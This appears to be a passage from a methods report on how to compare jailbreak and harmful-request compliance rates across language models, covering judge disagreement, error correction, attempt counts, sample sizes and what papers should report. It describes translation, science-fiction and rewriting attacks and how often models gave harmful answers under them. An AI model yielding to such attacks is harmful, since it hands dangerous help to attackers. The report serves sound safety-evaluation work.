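The gap varies widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters. If all eight models carry equal weight, the five larger ones average close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to direct requests. Maple and colleagues list real robustness among the possible reasons, but also failure to understand the altered prompts, errors by the judge, and refusals triggered by the style of the attack, so a small or negative gap is not enough to show that a model is safe.

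Pairing the requests keeps the harmful aim constant within each comparison, but a different set of requests could change the gap even if the attacks were equally strong. If an attack makes every request easier by the same amount, the logistic model gives a much larger gap when the direct rate is 20% than when it is 5%.

The direct rate depends on how MLCommons chose the requests. Maple and colleagues ran AILuminate's roughly 12,000 public practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of the top 75 in each category. A prompt at the top of this ranking had drawn unsafe responses from two of the 12 models, or 17%. The direct rate on the eight tested models would probably have been different if the threshold had been one model or four. The benchmark's own judge did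 the screening, and it tends to label safe responses as unsafe, so a few prompts may have qualified because of its errors.

Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train on open prompts and optimise against open judges, which would improve scores without improving robustness. The researchers therefore publish the method, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates, but withhold the altered prompts, the attack code and the judge's component models. Only authorised auditors can inspect the withheld material and reproduce the results, whereas JailbreakBench chose to make its results reproducible for everyone.

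The secrecy is incomplete for now, because the base prompts come from the public half of AILuminate. MLCommons plans to switch to the private half in later versions. Secrecy also limits which models MLCommons can test, because a prompt sent to a closed model usually goes to the company that runs the model. Maple and colleagues cite control over data retention as one reason for testing only open-weight models in this version.

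### Developers' private sets

AI companies also test their models on prompts they don't share. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5 on "our standard evaluations", mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The summary names no public prompt set for this result. The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise refers to "our standard set of safety evaluations".

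Private sets can be much larger than academic ones, which reduces sampling error. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 5,000 standard prompts per category. A company can also base its prompts on misuse it sees in its own service, although outsiders can't check how well the prompts match that misuse.

The choice of prompts still affects the result. The same summary gives an overall harmless rate of 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Anthropic had only just added that category, and on the previous selection of topics the two models might have looked equally safe.

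Private sets can saturate as well. Anthropic had added "experimental, higher-difficulty" evaluations to a system card in February 2026, but Mythos Preview had a higher harmless rate on the harder prompts (99.14%) than on the standard ones. The drug category may have pulled down the standard rate, or the prompts Anthropic expected to be hard may not have been hard for this model.

Private test suites also change between releases. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. A new model's rate on these tests is comparable with an older model's only if Anthropic reruns the older model on the updated version. Comparing models within one card is therefore safer than comparing rates across cards, and readers have no way to compare a rate from one company's private suite with another company's rate.

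Anthropic releases some of its tests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reports results on an open-source set of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Anyone can run that set on a competitor's model, but it measures political even-handedness, not whether a model refuses harmful requests.

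## How can two compliance rates be compared fairly?

If one paper reports that a model complied with 15% of harmful requests and another reports 25% for a different model, the gap could come from the models, the prompts, the judges or the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is that each rate validly measures its quantity.

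### What each rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a compliance rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker gets a harmful answer to a harmful request. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer, the distribution the requests are drawn from, and the test conditions, such as the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts. If two papers differ in any of these, their rates may estimate different quantities, and larger samples won't make them comparable. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one has the same fault. The new drug might look better only because its patients had less time to die.

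To show that one model is safer than another, a study needs to use the same criterion, requests and conditions for both. If it is instead measuring the effect of the prompt set, it needs to change only the requests and keep the model, criterion and conditions the same.

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, the measurements can be invalid. The prompts might include harmless questions, as Chu and colleagues' set did, or the judge might mislabel the answers. Rates from the same test also stop being comparable if a developer adds the benchmark to the training data between two versions of a model, because the second rate no longer measures what the first one did.

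A fair comparison doesn't always require identical tests. A researcher comparing a model's behaviour in English and French has to use different prompts, and perhaps different judges, but can apply the same definition of harm to both.

These conditions matter only for claims about rates, because one harmful answer is enough to show that a failure is possible.

### Eight judges on identical responses

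Bin Safi gave eight language models the same instructions and had each judge the same 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 900 from Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how much the compliance rates depend on the judge.

| Judge | Qwen compliance | Gemma compliance | Qwen non-refusal | Gemma non-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
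| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

On the Qwen responses, the compliance and non-refusal rates each vary by 23 or 24 percentage points between judges. But the highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest.

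The three smallest judges account for most of that ratio, because they label compliant answers as evasive. Of the 152 Qwen responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled compliant, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 118 evasive, 26 refusals and only eight compliant. This is probably because the judge's instructions mention fiction, role-play and general overviews as forms of evasion, and several attacks ask for answers in those forms.

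Overall agreement between judges hides this fault. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of the Gemma responses as compliant, yet its labels matched Gemini's on 78.0% of them because most were refusals.

Even without the three small judges, compliance on the Qwen responses ranges from 12.2% to 24.8% depending on the judge. Two papers that differ only in their judge could therefore report rates almost 13 points apart, and readers could mistake that gap for an effect of the prompt set.

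Qwen had a higher compliance rate than Gemma under all eight judges. But if one team had used Llama 3.3 70B to judge Qwen (12.2%) and another had used Claude Opus 5 to judge Gemma (19.9%), Gemma would have looked less safe. Using the same judge for both models can preserve their order even when their actual compliance rates are uncertain.

Human annotators gave higher rates than any of the judges. When their labels are weighted to represent all 900 responses, the estimated compliance rates are 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. The interval for Gemma runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so the labels can't show which model complied more. Bin Safi gave the annotators a looser criterion, which counted even a brief answer as compliance, so some of the difference between the annotators and the judges may not be judge error.

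Decisions about how to label borderline responses can also change a rate. Some responses answered the opposite of the request, such as how to protect card data instead of how to steal it. After the first round of labelling, Bin Safi decided to count these as evasive, not as refusals. This and two other label changes raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate for Qwen from 42.3% to 58.7%, but its compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%.

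The choice of judge affects comparisons between attacks too. The translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested ranked first of eight by keyword matching (96.0%) and last by content grading (2.7%).

A third judge, a trained classifier, measured 62.7% compliance for the translation attacks, far more than content grading did. But it measured 0% for the science-fiction attack, compared with 37.3% from content grading. Since neither judge is consistently stricter, no fixed correction would convert the results of one into those of the other.

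### One judge with twelve sets of instructions

Two papers can name the same judge model and still give it different instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 versions of the instructions on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same definition of harm in each. Some versions told the judge to examine each claim separately, and some gave it the role of a safety expert.

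On HarmBench, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Rephrasing the instructions while keeping the same structure and role changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points.

DeepSeek V3 had the highest compliance rate with every version, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. With one version, GLM-5 had a rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8%. With another, GLM-5 had 15.0% and Sonnet had 16.8%. A reader could trust the finding that DeepSeek V3 complied most, but not a claim about whether GLM-5 or Sonnet was safer.

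The effect of the instructions also depends on the prompts. Across the 12 versions, the rate on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a team that leaves them out would probably see the overall rate vary much less. The study has no human labels, so it can show that the versions disagree but not which is most accurate.

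### Judge errors that differ between models

Using the same judge and instructions for both models is still not enough if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the expected rate with one response per prompt:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags.

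In their example, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, a 14-point difference caused entirely by the judge's errors. This would happen if the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second.

Real judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so for other models. In another of their comparisons, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

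If a researcher knows the error rates for each model, rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate:

α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the first model in the example, this is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. For the second, it is (46 − 16)/(76 − 16), also 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If people had labelled just 50 harmless answers and the judge had wrongly flagged 15 of them, the estimated FPR of 30% would have a standard error of more than six percentage points.

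Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judging methods with human labels on two datasets. JADES, which divides each request into parts and scores them separately, was the most accurate on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. However, the team that proposed JADES also created one of the datasets, and Mu ran five of the methods on a different language model from the ones their creators used.

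A judge's overall rate can be nearly right even when many of its labels are wrong. On the second dataset, people labelled 73 of 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench method, run on Mu's model, was right about 85.5% of the responses. Its reported precision and accuracy imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged about 30 other responses. Its overall rate would therefore be about 26%, close to the true 22% only because most of its errors cancelled, which might not happen on another model or prompt set.

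### Unequal numbers of attempts

The number of attempts can create an even larger gap. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a paper that allows ten attempts could report about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while one that allows a single attempt could report 5%, even with the same model, prompts and judge.

Readers can't use this formula to convert one published rate into the other, because the result depends on how the chances vary between prompts.

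Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if its errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 39.5% of prompts as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be unreliable when each prompt gets many attempts.

Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one response per request for the science-fiction attack and up to 25 for an attack that rewrites the request. The science-fiction attack succeeded 32% of the time and the rewriting attack 64%. When each was allowed up to five responses, the rates were 66% for science fiction and 16% for rewriting. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches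 to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

An attack that makes many attempts should also be compared with the same number of direct requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Chu and colleagues' prompts without an attack, Llama 2 7B answered 83% of them at least once. The best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues tested on this model scored 88%, and many of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is uncertain, but repeated asking could account for most of the best attack's success.

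Papers don't always make clear how they combine attempts. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one version of an attack works, while Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the single best version across all prompts. Suppose an attack has five versions, and each works on a different two of ten prompts. The attack would score 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

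### Designing a comparison of two models

To find out which of two models complies less with direct requests, a researcher should send both every prompt in several sets, such as the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the 313 in StrongREJECT and the 300 in HarmBench that don't concern copyright. Both models should have the same standing instructions, temperature and length limit. If the aim is instead to compare two products as customers use them, each model should keep its own instructions and filters, and the conclusion should be about the products.

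Sampling five responses per prompt from each model would show which prompts a model complies with only some of the time. This would reduce the variance from differences between responses to the same prompt, but not the variance from differences between prompts. The researcher should report the average compliance rate over the five responses separately from the share of prompts with at least one compliant response.

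One judge should label all the responses without knowing which model produced them. People should then check a sample of its labels for each model. A random sample would contain few compliant answers if compliance is low, so it makes sense to oversample responses that the judge labelled compliant or evasive and to weight the results accordingly. This reduces precision. The 99 Qwen responses that Bin Safi's annotators rated gave only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 59.

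Saving the result for every prompt lets researchers see where the models differ. It also lets others remove faulty prompts, apply different category weights or compare a third model on the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study because other researchers had not saved detailed enough records.

The researcher should report the difference between the models' compliance rates on each set before averaging. Pooling the 713 prompts would give StrongREJECT 44% of the weight only because it is the largest set. If the same model complies less on all three sets, the claim that it is safer has broader support, but three overlapping sets can't represent every kind of harmful request.

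### The prompt is the unit

Running nine attacks on each of 100 requests produces 900 responses, but they are not independent because each request is used nine times. If a model responded to each request in the same way under all nine attacks, the extra 800 responses would add no information. A confidence interval calculated as if all 900 responses were independent would then be a third as wide as it should be.

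Real responses usually fall between fully independent and identical. Bin Safi resampled whole requests and got an interval of 8.2 to 22.6 points for the gap between MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. Treating all 900 responses as independent would have given roughly 8.8 to 22.0. The difference is small, probably because the result depended heavily on the attack and every request went through all nine attacks. Researchers can't know in advance that the difference will be small, so treating the request as the unit is safer.

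The same resampling works for a comparison of two models, as long as each prompt drawn brings all of both models' responses with it.

Near copies of a request should count as one unit. AdvBench's 24 bomb requests, for example, should enter or leave each resample together, as should the copies of a request that appears in two of the sets under test.

### How many prompts are enough?

A common target is 80% power, meaning that if the models really differ by the stated amount, four out of five such studies would find an interval that excludes zero. For two models tested on separate groups of independent prompts, with one response per prompt, the number needed in each group is approximately

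n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 95% interval with the 80% power. For rates of 15% and 25%, n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875)/0.01, or about 250 prompts per group. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many.

Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces this number. Some prompts are easy to get answered by either model and others are hard, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out when the researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt. The formula becomes

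n = 7.84 × (u − d²)/d²

where d is the difference between the two rates and u is the share of prompts on which the models behave differently. The table applies it to models with rates of 15% and 25%.

| Both comply | Only the less safe model complies | Only the safer model complies | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 21.25% | 11.25% | about 250 |
| 12% | 13% | 3% | about 120 |
| 15% | 10% | 0% | about 70 |

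In the top row, the models' results are unrelated, so using the same prompts for both doesn't make the comparison more precise. In the bottom row, the less safe model answers every prompt the safer one does, and 70 prompts are enough. If each model tended to answer the prompts the other refused, the comparison would need more than 250, but this is unlikely when both have learned to refuse similar things.

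With the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench, a researcher would have only about a 43% chance of detecting this difference if the results were unrelated, and about a 73% chance with the overlap in the middle row.

These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, so a researcher would need more of them from a set with many near copies.

Pairing makes the estimated difference more precise, but the difference still depends on which prompts are in the set. Suppose every prompt on which the two models disagree asks for legal or medical advice. A paired test could give strong evidence of a ten-point difference, yet a set without advice requests would show no difference. Testing more prompts with the same mix of requests would only narrow the confidence interval around ten points.

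### What a paper should report

Bin Safi proposes a minimum of eight items for jailbreak studies, most of them about the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a rate measures, making sure the quantities are comparable, checking that the prompts are really harmful, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. The following list combines their advice and adds more detail about the prompts:

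1. What counts as a harmful answer, and which population of requests the prompts stand for.
2. The exact version of each prompt set, the prompts used from it, and how the researchers chose and checked them.
3. The target model's version, settings and test date, the attack, and the number of attempts per prompt.
4. The judge model, its full instructions and settings, and its rules for evasive, garbled and protective answers.
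5. How often the judge used each label, and how often it changed its own verdict when asked again.
6. The judge's error rates for each model and attack, with the number of human labels, or a statement that nobody checked them.
7. The compliance rate and the non-refusal rate, with intervals that treat the prompt as the unit.
8. The rate for each set and category, and a standardised rate with its category weights.
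9. The result for every prompt, in a file that other researchers can use.

Label counts are especially useful because they take no extra work to report. Llama 3.1 8B, acting as judge, labelled 720 of Gemma's answers as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance. Those counts would give a reader reason to check some of the evasive answers by hand, even without a second judge.

Readers can compare standardised rates from two papers only if both papers use the same categories and weights. Publishing the category rates as well is useful because readers can then apply other weights.

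Some items are hard to provide. Bin Safi met seven of the eight proposed requirements but could not give the size of two judge models because their developers keep it secret. Researchers who test closed models may also not know whether the system behind a model's name has changed. In those cases, the paper should say what is unknown.

Reporting everything on the list lets a reader see that one paper used ten attempts and another used one, but it doesn't make their rates comparable. Only a new test or sufficiently detailed records can remove that difference.

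### The cost, and whether shorter tests help

The example design would require 713 × 2 × 5 = 7,130 responses and as many verdicts from the judge. Putting each request through nine attacks would raise both numbers to 64,170. Bin Safi told annotators to expect about 75 minutes for 100 responses, so having two people label 200 responses from each model would take about ten hours in total.

Adaptive testing could reduce the number of responses needed. In the method that Spagliardi and colleagues tested, a program starts with an estimate of a model's safety and picks the prompt whose response should improve that estimate most. This is usually a prompt with high discrimination that the model has a moderate chance of answering. The program updates the estimate after each response and then picks another prompt.

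Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well the shortened tests reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models held out of the fitting. They aimed for an average rank correlation of 0.90. The adaptive method reached this with six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts and 51 of the 1,000 in Anthropic's red-teaming data. On HarmBench, it reached 0.90 with 17 of 400 prompts, but 17 chosen at random did slightly better, at 0.92. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556.

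Even with a correlation of 0.90, a shortened test can put models with similar compliance rates in the wrong order. If it swapped the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on, every model would be in the wrong place, but the rank correlation would still be 0.94. These tests may therefore be good enough to separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but not to choose between two with similar rates.

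Adaptive tests are poorly suited to measuring compliance rates. They select prompts that each model has a middling chance of answering, so the raw rate on those prompts is a poor guide to how the model would do on the full set. The models also receive different prompts, so a researcher can't pair their results or compare them by category.

A fixed subset avoids the last problem because every model gets the same prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues found that such subsets could also cut the number of prompts by at least 80% on most of the benchmarks where the adaptive method reached 0.90. But selecting prompts that separate models well may produce a compliance rate considerably different from the full set's. The selection also depends on the models used to make it, so a subset that separates this year's models might be less useful for next year's.

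A random subset is better for estimating the full set's compliance rate, provided that the researcher publishes the subset and uses it for every model. The estimate is unbiased, but with 17 prompts and a rate of 15%, its standard error would be almost nine percentage points. If the budget is limited, cutting the number of responses per prompt usually reduces precision less than cutting the number of prompts.
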